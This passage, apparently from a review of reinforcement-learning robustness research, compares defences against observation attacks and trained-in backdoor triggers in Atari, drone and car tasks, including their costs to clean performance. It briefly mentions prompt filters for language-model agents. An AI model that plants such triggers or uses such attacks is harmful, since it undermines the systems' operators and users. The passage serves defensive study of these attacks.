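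*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) reports a similar result for trained-in triggers in an Atari game. For each of four trigger patterns, the defended and undefended agents scored the same when the trigger was absent (1.000 for three patterns and 0.940 for the fourth). When the trigger was present, scores ranged from −0.147 to 0.053 without the defence and from 0.787 to 0.973 with it. The test might not reveal a slight loss of skill, however, because three of the scores without the trigger were already perfect in every run.

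Text filters for language-model agents also vary, and DataFilter cost the agent far fewer tasks than PromptArmor did.

#### Losses that buy little protection

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), agents that gave up more performance without an attack were not consistently safer. The paper tests simulated cars and drones that have to do a task while keeping down a separate "cost", which measures unsafe behaviour.

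Training under attack can cut an agent's reward by about half when there is no attack, and it does not guarantee safety. In one paper, it lowered the clean reward in a drone task from 1,137 to 553. In a car task, it reduced the cost under random perturbations from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the cost was 65 to 72 when the paper's own attack chose the perturbations. The paper tested only one trained agent for each combination of task and defence in this comparison, so the exact figures might change with another agent. A different training method, FO-COPS, gave up much less reward in another car task. Its cars drove more slowly and earned 721 to 794 without an attack, compared with 853 for undefended cars. Under the strongest attack, their cost was 29 to 68 instead of 257.

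#### Adjusting how much the agent gives up

Part of the loss depends on settings that the defender can change. With rounding, the setting is the number of allowed values, and Luu and colleagues found that too few of them lower clean performance. In methods such as SA-DQN, the setting is a weight λ. The agent learns by making

ordinary training loss + λ × robustness penalty

as small as possible. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Researchers usually try several values and keep the best one fixed throughout training.

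Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust λ during training instead. The defender chooses the lowest reward d the agent should earn under the worst attack, and training maximises the ordinary reward subject to that limit. λ increases when the agent falls short of d and decreases when it meets the limit, so the agent doesn't give up clean performance for protection the defender didn't ask for.

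This method can remove unnecessary caution, but it can't remove a real conflict between reward under attack and reward without one. In the three-state ring, a defender who requires 25 points under attack has to accept 75 when there is no attack. The method also estimates the worst attack, because computing it exactly would be too slow. Andam and colleagues derive these estimates from limits on how much reward an attack can take away, and they correct the constant in the limit behind SA-DQN's penalty. At γ = 0.99, it should be 20,000 times the largest reward instead of about 19,800, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than the original paper claimed.

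In Freeway, the best defence also seems to depend on the attack. Among the defended agents in Sun and Zheng's tests, Radial-DQN scored highest without an attack and under attacks of up to 3/255, while DP-DQN-F scored highest at 15/255. This fits, but doesn't prove, their conjecture that no fixed policy is best against every attack. Luu and colleagues' combination of Radial and rounding might do well in both cases, but they tested it in Freeway only up to 5/255.
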